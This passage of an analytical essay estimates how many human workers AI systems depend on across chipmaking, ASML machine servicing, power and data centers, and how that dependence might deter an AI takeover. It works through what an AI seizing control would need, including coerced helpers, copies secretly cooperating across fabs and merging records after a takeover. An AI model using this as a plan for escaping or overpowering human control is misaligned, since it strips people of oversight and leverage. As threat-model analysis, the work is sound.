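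If Reed is right, an AI system couldn't master chipmaking in secret before a takeover. It would have to learn while companies were using it in their fabs, which Cotra expects them to do. Needing real results would be less of an obstacle after a takeover, because a system that controlled the fabs could get as many as it wanted, though only as fast as wafers move through them.

### Edison's filaments and Bostrom's Lego bricks

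As an example of trial and error that intelligence can't replace, Lee gives Edison's search through 1,600 filament materials. Lee notes in Understanding AI that Edison called genius one percent inspiration and said that "everything comes from the outside". Bostrom's answer was to choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, as in his example of Lego bricks. Similarly, engineers who train robots with randomized physics look for a way of walking that works on every floor instead of measuring each floor's friction.

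Edison's search is weaker evidence for Lee's argument than it first appears, because the tests could have been run in parallel. Testing 1,600 materials would take more than four years at one a day, but about a month at 50 a day. Better knowledge would also have shortened the list, since a modern engineer would soon think of tungsten, which has the highest melting point of any metal.

But tungsten is brittle. Even knowing it was the right material, General Electric needed years of experiments before it could draw the metal into fine, flexible wire around 1910. Lee's argument seems stronger for this kind of problem, which yield engineers also face.

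An AI system could follow Bostrom's advice in chipmaking by choosing chips that are easier to make. Older designs have larger features, which tolerate more variation, and a chip with spare circuits can work despite a few defects. But such chips are slower or use more power for the same work. That might be acceptable to a system whose only goal was to survive, but a system that aimed to grow quickly would have more reason to make advanced chips and accept the testing they require.

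An AI might only just finish the testing in time if the less favorable estimate of chip life is right. AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years would allow 20 to 28 production runs of three months each. If experienced companies reach good yields in one to two years, that is four to eight runs. An AI that needed three times as many would take three to six years. It could start replacing its chips before most of them failed, but it would have little time to spare if anything else went wrong. It would also need people or robots to keep the fab clean, supplied and in repair throughout.

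## The human work that AI chips and data centers still require

Today people do that cleaning, supplying and repairing. They also mine the metals in AI chips, build the machines that print the circuits, and look after the data centers and power stations. Losing some of these workers would affect an AI system sooner than losing others. If the power workers vanished, it might lose its electricity within days, but if the engineers at chip factories vanished, its existing chips would go on working for years. The number of people it needs therefore depends on whether its goal is only to keep running, to replace chips as they wear out, or to grow.

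### Mining and materials

The compute supply chain is everything needed to make and run AI chips. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of this chain, divides it into 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of them, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, dominates the supply of the very pure quartz that chipmaking requires.

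The chip designer Nvidia got its tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies, according to *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025). AI hardware also needs copper, silver, nickel, palladium and several other metals.

Some mines need few people on site. Iron-ore companies in Western Australia run driverless trucks and trains from control rooms more than a thousand kilometers away, although crews at the mines still repair the vehicles and handle the explosives. Elsewhere, people dig up tin and tantalum ore with hand tools. Mining employs about 20 million people worldwide, but AI chips use so little metal that an AI system would need only a small fraction of those workers. Many mining jobs take weeks or months to learn, while refining materials to the purity chipmakers want probably takes years to learn well.

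An AI system that lost its human miners could get metal from scrap for a while, since a chip contains very little metal and discarded electronics are plentiful. Chemicals are harder to stockpile. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers spread on wafers, typically spoils within about a year.

### The machines that print chips

No rival exists for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company has more than 44,000 employees, and outside suppliers provide about 80% of its bill of materials. Two German companies supply the mirrors (Zeiss) and the lasers (Trumpf). The Samsung engineer who explained why nobody can simulate a fab's yield says that assembling one machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

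The engineer's essay gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines per quarter in one place and 65 per year in another. The yearly figure is correct. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 44 EUV machines sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 of its standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by October the company was saying even this wouldn't fully meet demand.

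ASML's employees help keep its machines working after they are installed in a fab. The company has around 10,000 customer support employees, including service engineers and specialists who tune the machines for each customer. ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance* gives a narrower count of more than 6,000 engineers for more than 4,000 machines, or about 1.5 engineers per machine. A 40-hour work week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so at any moment roughly one engineer is on duty for every three machines.

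ASML has nine training centers. The one in Phoenix, which opened fully in 2025, should train more than 1,000 engineers a year, according to Arizona Commerce Authority's *ASML Unveils Technical Academy In Phoenix* (2025). ASML also stations hundreds of engineers inside Arizona's fabs. Anyone who seized a fab but did not control ASML would soon need these engineers and the company's spare parts.

It could do without new machines for much longer. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of the PAS 5500s, a model from the early 1990s that ASML wants to keep going until at least 2035. Some of the machine's electronic parts are obsolete, and ASML is losing knowledge of it as experienced engineers retire. The remaining engineers are recovering old documentation, taking parts apart to learn how they work, and redesigning critical components.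 The case supports both sides of the argument about know-how, because ASML has forgotten some of what it knew about its own machine but has worked much of it out again. However, its engineers had working machines to study and colleagues to ask, and the PAS 5500 is far simpler than an EUV machine.

### What people do in a fab

Very few people handle wafers in a modern fab. Automatic carriers move the wafers from machine to machine, and each machine runs its own program. The Samsung engineer says that fabs making advanced chips have automated everything except maintaining and repairing the equipment. Technicians clean the machines, replace worn parts and get them running again after a fault. Engineers, many of them at desks, work out why chips are failing and decide which settings to change.

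TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has more than 83,000 employees. SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of them work in Taiwan, where the company has over 90% of its capacity.

The Samsung engineer says new technicians can start entry-level jobs after quick-start courses of eight to ten weeks, while certificates take up to a year and a full technician's qualification takes a two-year degree. The engineer thinks the shortage of technicians in the United States is a training problem that AI could help solve with better courses. But these courses need experienced teachers, and a newcomer who knows how to change a seal may still need years to learn to recognize an unusual fault.

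The engineer also expects sufficiently capable AI to take over the desk work. In the essay's scenario, AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and the jobs of process, equipment and yield engineers get done 100 to 1,000 times faster. This is close to Cotra's view of how quickly AI will acquire know-how, but the engineer doesn't think the faster work would produce many more chips.

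### How much faster AI could make chips

The essay estimates that such AI, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20–30% over the next two or three years. Capacity for advanced chips, which an industry association expects to grow by 14% a year, would instead grow by 16.8–18.2%. After three years, the world would have only about 8–11% more capacity than it would have otherwise.

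The main reasons are physical. A fab takes two to four years to build, and the concrete alone needs about a month to reach full strength. Buyers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. New equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that appear only with use, and engineers can't reach good yields without processing real wafers.

Humanoid robots add little to a chip fab because few jobs there are left for them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise production by less than one percent. A robot that fitted the wrong one of two similar seals could cost the fab an enormous amount of money, so its operators would want months of testing before relying on the robot.

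This is bad for the growth forecast, but it is also a reason to doubt that companies will race to remove the last people from their fabs, since a technician's salary is tiny next to the price of a $300 million machine. Cotra would presumably answer that the profit comes from opening more fabs, but the engineer doesn't think technicians limit that either.

The engineer calls the 20–30% figure a guess, and it may be too low. Fabs had roughly 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025, so 65 more would increase the number by about a fifth in one year, without help from the AI that the essay imagines. Engineers have also upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to match ASML's current standard model, which prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor. Chip output won't rise by as much as these figures suggest, because chipmakers are using EUV for more layers of each chip and capacity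 at every other step has to grow too. Still, ordinary demand seems enough to produce growth near the top of the engineer's range.

The essay lists developments that would change the engineer's mind, including ASML producing more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. ASML tentatively plans to produce about half that many in 2028.

Slow growth also does not imply dependence on people. If a fab run by robots expanded by 18% a year, its growth would be slow by the standards of AI, but its owner would no longer need technicians. The estimate is therefore evidence against a sudden explosion in chip production, but much weaker evidence about how long people will have leverage over AI.

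### Progress toward fabs without people

Companies are automating maintenance one task at a time. In December 2024, Lam Research announced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart that helps maintain etching machines. It tightens bolts, fits some replacement parts and cleans inside the machines more consistently than people do, but staff still move it between machines and deal with whatever it wasn't built for.

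AI also helps people decide what to repair. ASML says its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines and make preventive maintenance more efficient. This reduces unexpected failures and produces records of faults that could train later systems.

No company seems to have shown that an advanced fab can run for long without maintenance staff. The closest example is a fab where nobody needs to be on the production floor most of the time, but it would still stop if nobody came to fix a broken machine.

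### Moving know-how to Arizona

TSMC's Phoenix site is probably the best recent test of how well chipmaking skill transfers between countries. The company trained American employees in Taiwan and also brought experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona. The site employs more than 3,000 people, according to Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable*. More than half are American hires, and the rest are Taiwanese employees, mostly on temporary assignments to train others.

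Fortune (2024) reports that early in the project TSMC couldn't find enough skilled people to install advanced equipment, and that there were disputes over safety and management. The company postponed full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, and at the second from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. It has since sped up work on the second.

Progress was fast once the machines were in place. The first fab began making trial wafers in April 2024, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. By October, TrendForce's *TSMC’s First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024) had reported a TSMC executive's statement that yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) reports that the site now makes money.

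The yield figure deserves some caution, since it came from the company and covered early production. TSMC was also copying a process it had already perfected at home. But TSMC lost most of its time before the fab opened, when it was short of people to install the equipment. The skill of running the fab well was easier to transfer, at least with experienced colleagues in the building.

This weakens Lee's suspicion that American fabs lag mainly because Taiwanese expertise is hard to move. It doesn't test his thought experiment, in which all the experts disappear. An AI ruler could have TSMC's staff train newcomers within a year or two, as TSMC did, but not if it had killed or alienated that staff.

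### Packaging and memory

As of May 2026, according to Borecraft, wafers made in Arizona for AI chips were still being flown to Taiwan, where machines cut them into chips, test them and package them. An AI chip's package holds one or more processors beside several stacks of memory, all joined by very fine wiring. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory stacks.

Machines place the parts, while people load materials, maintain the equipment and look into failures. Operators on older packaging lines can probably learn their jobs in weeks. Advanced packaging needs more skill because mistakes multiply. If a package has one processor and eight memory stacks, and each of the nine attaches correctly 99% of the time, only about 91% of the packages will work:

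0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91

A failure at this stage also wastes a processor that has already spent months in the fab. Globaia lists packaging and stacked memory among the stages where customers wait years for supply. A captor who had learned to run the fabs would still need a second group of specialists, many of them in different companies and countries.

### Data centers

Data centers need far fewer people. Software automatically moves work off broken servers, so technicians mainly replace failed parts, run cables, and maintain the cooling and electrical equipment. A large site usually has hundreds of permanent staff at most. Many learn the basic tasks within months, though an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years.

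A data center can run for a long time without maintenance. In 2018, Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel container and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody touched the servers for two years, and they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land, possibly because the container was filled with dry nitrogen and there were no people inside to bump the equipment.

AI chips run hotter and are less reliable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them, faults in the chips or their attached memory interrupted the work more than 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, the cluster would lose 8% or 9% of its chips in a year if every fault were permanent and nobody made repairs. AI Impacts estimates that graphics chips last five to seven years, which implies a loss of 14–20% a year once their ages are evenly spread. Either way, most of the chips would still be working after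 a year without repairs.

A leaking pipe or a failed pump elsewhere in the building could shut down a whole hall of working chips. Robots still have trouble with cables, and no robot that can do most repairs in an ordinary data center appears to be in regular use.

### Power

Electricity is the most urgent need. Backup generators at a data center typically have enough fuel for a day or two, and then someone has to deliver more.

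Solar farms can run for long periods with nobody on site, and software already balances much of the supply and demand on a grid. But gas and coal plants need operators, mechanics and a steady flow of fuel, and line crews have to repair damage from storms and falling trees. In the United States, an apprentice line worker trains for about four years, and a nuclear reactor operator trains for up to two years before getting a license.

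These skills take time to learn, but millions of people in nearly every country have them, and manuals and public training courses cover much of the knowledge. By contrast, a few companies employ most of the people who know how to run an advanced fab. These fab workers are the hardest to replace, but an AI system could do without them for years, while the workers it would need sooner are fairly easy to replace. The tacit-knowledge deterrent depends mainly on the fab workers, so it would be much stronger against an AI system that planned several years ahead than against one that only needed to get through the next year.

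Globaia also reports waits of years for new large transformers, so an AI system would need factories for those too in order to grow.

### A rough count

In a debate with Lee about AI's dependence on people, Cotra guessed that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole system, including how much of TSMC's physical work is already automated and how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs".

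The crude count below assumes that AI data centers draw 50 gigawatts. It treats ASML as one of five equally sized equipment makers, because Globaia says that four others control most of the remaining market. Only the figures for TSMC and ASML come from company counts. The rest are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Work | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|
| Running: data centers | 2 per megawatt | 100,000 |
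| Running: power stations, grid and fuel | 4,000 per gigawatt | 200,000 |
| Running: networks, water and spare parts | Guess | 100,000 |
| Replacing: processor fabs | TSMC's staff, rounded | 80,000 |
| Replacing: memory fabs | Guess | 150,000 |
| Replacing: servicing fab machines | 5 × ASML's 10,000 support staff | 50,000 |
| Replacing: packaging, testing and server assembly | Guess | 300,000 |
| Replacing: materials, chemicals and machine parts | Guess | 750,000 |
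| Expanding: building fab machines | 5 × ASML's other 34,000 staff | 170,000 |
| Expanding: parts for those machines | Guess | 500,000 |
| Expanding: construction, power equipment and extra mining | Guess | 2,500,000 |

All these people also need food, housing, medicine and transport. An AI ruler that gave them only the basics might need two supporting workers for each person in the table, while something closer to a normal economy might need nine. Children and retired people would add to these totals.

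| Aim | Direct workers | With 2 supporters each | With 9 supporters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing chips running for a year | 0.4 million | 1.2 million | 4 million |
| Also replace worn-out chips | 1.7 million | 5.2 million | 17 million |
| Also expand | 4.9 million | 15 million | 49 million |

Cotra's guess looks reasonable for an AI population that keeps growing as it does now. Surviving for one year might take only a tenth as many people. But the result depends heavily on the number of supporters and on the assumption that the AI system could identify exactly the workers it needed and keep them supplied.

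The count for replacing chips may be too high, because replacement takes less production than growth. Suppose the number of AI chips has been doubling every year, so half of them are less than a year old. If chips last six years, replacing them takes about a sixth of the total each year, which is a third of what fabs made in the past year. An AI system could then leave most production lines idle, but it couldn't dismiss two-thirds of the specialists, because even one line needs someone who understands each kind of machine.

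The fab and service staff in the table total 280,000, about a sixth of the direct workers needed to run and replace chips. They include the people whose knowledge would be hardest to recover, but also many who do ordinary office work. Even those with rare knowledge are too numerous for an AI system to replace with a few volunteers.

### If the number fell to thousands

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, she says, AI could take over with the help of a small group of people it had coerced or who were willing to betray everyone else.

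The strength of the deterrent depends on how many people have each essential skill compared with how many the AI needs, not just on the total number of workers it needs. If an AI system needed 5,000 people without special skills, only one person in every 1.7 million would have to agree, and no boycott could realistically prevent that. If only 5,000 people in the world could service a certain machine and the AI needed all of them, each would have a lot of leverage. But if it needed only 50, the other 4,950 could refuse without effect.

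Automation could reduce the total quickly without eliminating it. If robots took over 99% of the direct work needed to run and replace chips, about 17,000 jobs would remain, plus the people who supported those workers. Lee thinks the remaining jobs would be too scattered for a few thousand people to do. He also argues that an AI system that needed only a thousand human bodies could probably use a thousand unreliable robots instead and keep repairing them. If he is right, AI would depend on a few thousand people only briefly, because anything that shrank the workforce that far would soon make the remaining workers unnecessary too.

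## Who holds unwritten expertise and whether it is being recorded

To replace an expert, AI needs a source for what the expert knows. Companies spent heavily on recording people's work in 2025 and 2026, but most of the known spending went to office professions, and most of the public video shows common manual jobs. There is little public evidence of similar efforts to record the people who keep chip factories running.

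### Paying experts to teach

Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to write tasks for AI models and grade the answers. By late 2025 it was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make general-purpose AI models.

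茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months. At an average of $100 an hour, which is only a guess, that money would buy as much time as 4,000 people working full time over the same period. Advertised rates vary a lot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an offer of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, while AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists $80 to $90 for writing and reviewing tests about mineral exploration.

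Large parts of the economy still seem to be missing from AI tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests against official lists of what people do at work. Only 208 of 923 occupations had even one task with five or more test questions, and 90% of American working hours went to tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls these results provisional. It sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and it couldn't count the training tasks that AI companies keep private. It also found that tests were more likely to cover occupations with large total wages. Fab technicians are a small occupation, so their work may not be covered until later, unless the profits from making more chips make it a higher priority.

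### Recording ordinary work

Recording people as they work is cheaper than paying experts to explain themselves. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that new software would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens (Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026)). Many fab engineers also work at desks, and similar software could record which charts they look at before changing a setting, but not why a chart worried them.

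Companies record manual work with head-mounted cameras. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of recordings of skilled work, including wiring, engine repair and watchmaking, and compares it with earlier collections. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) used a 250-gram hat with six cameras to record workers during paid shifts in 11 countries. *IndEgo* (2025) is a much smaller collection from an industrial facility, but it includes recordings of people taking machines apart.

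| Collection | Hours of first-person video | Kind of work | People recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Manual labor | About 14,200 |
| HubEgo-100K | 10,124 | 30 kinds of skilled work | 12,227 |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Factory work | About 2,100 |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | 200 types of task | Not stated |
| IndEgo | 197 | Industrial tasks | Not stated |

(The figures for the two Egocentric collections come from dividing total hours by the average per worker.)

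Together these come to about 131,000 hours, roughly what 65 full-time workers do in a year. Private collections are larger; Dyna Robotics alone trained on a million hours. But even a large collection may include few rare skills. Manufacturing and assembly make up 5.4% of HubEgo-100K, or around 550 hours, and the median contributor recorded only 21 minutes. A technician recording for 21 minutes would probably not encounter a fault that happens once a year.

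The recordings also leave out much of the information a repair technician acts on. To protect privacy, Amirian and colleagues removed the sound and cut passages showing documents or screens. Footage of a repair would still show the technician's hands, but not the error code she read or the remark from a colleague that gave her the answer. Video in Egocentric-100K is only 456 by 256 pixels, which is probably too coarse to read most gauges.

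Some companies also interview or film staff who are about to retire. ASML's trouble with its old PAS 5500 machines suggests why a company might do this. Published results from these projects seem to be rare.

### A tool that learned from the best agents

The clearest measured case of AI learning unwritten skills from some workers and passing them to others comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support agents who answered small businesses' questions about a large American company's software. The average chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

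The company bought an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it. Its developer started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labeled with how long they took and whether the agent solved the problem. The developer gave more weight to chats by top performers.

The rollout mostly happened between the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before getting the tool, and only two people were available to teach it, so agents on the same team got access at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's output after she got the tool with the change over the same months among agents still waiting for it. Managers chose who went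 first, so they might have favored people who were about to improve anyway. But the estimated gain was larger when the researchers replaced each agent's own access date with the date her whole team, office or employer first got access.

Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output and a small drop in quality. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

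One would expect this pattern if the tool was spreading top performers' habits, since they would gain little from their own methods. The agents' writing also fits this explanation. The similarity between high- and low-skilled agents' text rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, and low-skilled agents changed their writing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too. The tool also improved agents' English and helped them find documents, so it is hard to say how much of the 15% came from top performers' habits.

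Still, nobody had to ask the best agents for their rules. A model trained on records of their work picked up patterns, including when to ask another question before offering a solution. A company can apparently codify tacit knowledge as a by-product of work when it already records everything a worker says and how each case turned out.

### Why repair is harder to capture

Support agents do their whole job at a keyboard, which leaves a detailed record, but few companies have similar records of repairs. A technician might write "replaced seal, leak fixed" and leave out the noise that made her suspect the seal. She may not learn for weeks whether the repair worked. A bad suggestion from an AI could also damage an expensive machine, rather than just annoy a customer.

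Rare problems need even better records. The support tool shortened chats by about 14% on moderately rare topics and by 10% or 11% on the most common and the rarest ones. When it had too few examples of a topic, it offered no suggestion.

Whether a fault is too rare to learn from depends on who keeps the records. If a fault occurs once every ten years on each machine, a fab with 20 machines would have it about twice a year. ASML services more than 4,000 machines, so it would encounter the fault about 400 times a year if they were all alike. They include many different models, which lowers the number, but equipment makers probably still have far better records of rare faults than any of their customers. Chipmakers, in turn, know which settings give good yields on their own products.

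### Secrecy and reasons to withhold

Lee expects, in Understanding AI, that useful knowledge will stay scattered among competing firms, and the way AI companies get their data supports this. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* explains that businesses don't want to hand over data that would help automate large parts of what they sell. AI companies therefore hire contractors who used to work at those businesses and know how they operate.

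This workaround would be weaker in chipmaking. Former engineers may be legally barred from describing a process, they leave without its logs and measurements, and what they remember goes out of date as the fab changes its machines. Passing secrets through an outside company also risks exposing them in a cyberattack. 茄子 reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed by July.

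Workers have their own reasons to withhold what they know. At a garment factory near Delhi, managers fixed small cameras to tailors' heads and said that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders. Some tailors suspected that the real purpose was AI. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back* reports that they pried the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices. One worker quoted in The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) would have preferred not to wear a camera that trained a robot. According to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, factories were paid to take part, and many workers were not fully told how companies would use the footage.

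Even an AI assistant meant to help workers can give them a reason to withhold what they know. Managers in the customer-support study warned that companies often raise performance targets when too many support agents meet them. An agent who revealed a faster method might earn a bonus for a while and then have to work that fast for ordinary pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward workers for the training data they produce.

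These motives will probably slow recording more often than they stop it. Cameras and keystroke loggers work without a worker's willing cooperation, and the tailors' employer got its footage without telling them the truth. If someone refuses to explain her work, a colleague may explain it for $400 an hour. Withholding knowledge should work best where only a few people have a skill and its important parts don't show on camera, as with some specialists in a fab.

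### AI that already works inside the firm

Cotra expects fabs to bring in AI systems themselves, and a fab's secrecy wouldn't keep out its own system. For example, TSMC's AI could learn from TSMC's records without the company sharing anything with Samsung.

This is a strong reply for any single company, but it doesn't follow that one AI system would learn everything. A deployed model's weights usually stay the same while it works. It reads a company's records when it needs them, and whatever it works out stays in notes and logs on that company's account. Business contracts commonly forbid the AI developer from training on this material. So two copies of the same model could work at rival fabs for years without either benefiting from what the other found.

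Companies may also increasingly train their own models. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says a growing number of businesses want to further train openly available models on their own work. Foody runs Mercor, which sells help with this, and 茄子 reports that Mercor expects AI model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If companies do this, each company's know-how would be in model weights that it controlled and had strong reason to guard.

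Some learning will cross between companies anyway, because equipment makers serve competing fabs. Foody says that what Mercor learns from AI developers helps it serve other businesses, and vice versa. Copies of a model trying to cooperate secretly might also find ways to exchange information, though moving fab data unnoticed would be hard if the company monitored its networks well.

In a takeover, though, the separation may matter less than it seems to. The system at each plant could keep running that plant without knowing anything about the others, as long as the systems cooperated, and once an AI system had control, it could ignore the contracts and merge the records. Rivalry between companies would therefore make it harder for an AI system to find out beforehand whether it could manage without people, but after a takeover, the know-how still out of its reach would mostly be what no company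 had recorded.

### When people lose the skill

People may also eventually depend on AI more than it depends on them if they stop practicing a job because AI does it for them.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides some measured evidence of this. It covered four colonoscopy centers in Poland that introduced AI to point out possible growths during examinations. Before the change, doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI, about a fifth lower. Patients weren't assigned at random, so differences between them may explain part of the drop.

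Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students that tested learning instead of established skill. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on math practice problems but scored 17% worse than other students on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

The customer-support study suggests the opposite. When the AI assistant went down for minutes or hours, experienced users still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. This gain grew with months of use and appeared mainly among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, take this as a sign that the tool didn't deskill its users. However, the estimates are noisy and measure how quickly a chat ended, not whether it solved the problem.

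The design of the tool may explain some of the difference. The support agents still ran every conversation and followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they kept practicing while they saw examples of good work. An AI system that did the whole job would give them no practice. Even in this study, the best agents followed more suggestions over time, although the quality of their work had slipped slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the tool will have fewer original solutions to learn from, though they found no sign of this in their data.

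Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much more than individual skill is at stake. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human labor to function. About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labor, which gives workers money to spend and businesses a reason to please them. If AI replaced most workers, both kinds of influence would weaken. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen through ordinary competition, without any AI system trying to seize control.

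They also predict "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop building skills because they expect AI to make them worthless. Someone who thinks robots will repair power lines in ten years may not start a line worker's apprenticeship, and her employer may not pay for it. The shortage of trained people would then become another reason to automate.

How a shortage of experts would affect the deterrent depends on whether AI has acquired their skill by then. If it has, people would lose both their bargaining power and their ability to manage without AI. If it hasn't, the remaining experts would have more leverage for as long as they kept working. AI would also have fewer people to learn from, and some know-how might disappear before anyone recorded it.

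Handing work to AI doesn't by itself lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. But those other ways exist only while enough people can still do the work. To preserve these alternatives, a country might have to pay people to practice jobs that AI already does more cheaply.

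## How long it would take to build and maintain enough robots

Even if AI systems learned everything that fab technicians, miners and line workers know, they would still need people to do the physical work until there were enough robots to do it. How long that took would depend on how many robots the work required, how fast production grew and how long each robot lasted.

### Production, prices and working life today

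Factories already use millions of robots, mostly arms fixed in one place. According to the International Federation of Robotics, companies installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, a little over twice as many as ten years earlier, and about 4.7 million were in use. The federation assumes each one lasts 12 years.

Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their production is growing far faster. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast shipments of more than 50,000 for 2026, about three times the total in its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. That forecast looks likely to be met, since DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months.

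Other counts differ a lot. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an even higher figure from a different Chinese industry body. These sources may define "humanoid" differently. But if output doubles every year, a twofold error in the starting number shifts the date of any later milestone by only about a year.

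Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of first-half shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing, or about 4,000 robots together. Most of these are in pilot projects, according to a Counterpoint analyst quoted in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, went beyond a pilot and planned to use seven robots, under an agreement described in Hannover Messe's *Human-centered infrastructure gives meaning to humanoid robotics* (2026).

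Announced targets are a poor guide to shipments. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, and Electrek reports that Musk admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work. Tesla has now begun early production on a line designed to make a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects the line to take at least a year to reach that rate, and doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027. Tesla also plans a line in Texas that could make ten million a year, but its latest quarterly report left the entry for Optimus capacity blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

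Simple models are already cheap. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. Both robots are light, and the basic G1 lacks dexterous hands.

Good figures on how long humanoid robots last are much harder to find. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory and run for more than 1,250 hours. A full-time human worker works about 2,000 hours a year. The company said the forearm had failed most often. No maker of humanoids seems to have published an independently measured average time between failures. Musk told investors that Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

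### How long ten million robots would take

In her debate with Lee, Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if good robots existed and production were clearly doubling every year. If makers built 10,000 in the first year, the total built after n years would be

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

After ten years that is about 10.2 million, half of them from the final year.

Ten million robots is a reasonable number to consider because it is about twice the 4.9 million direct workers in the rough count for a growing AI population. A robot that worked 120 hours a week at a third of human speed would do as much as one full-time person, so about half the robots could do the direct work. The rest would have to mine, build and repair for the robot industry itself.

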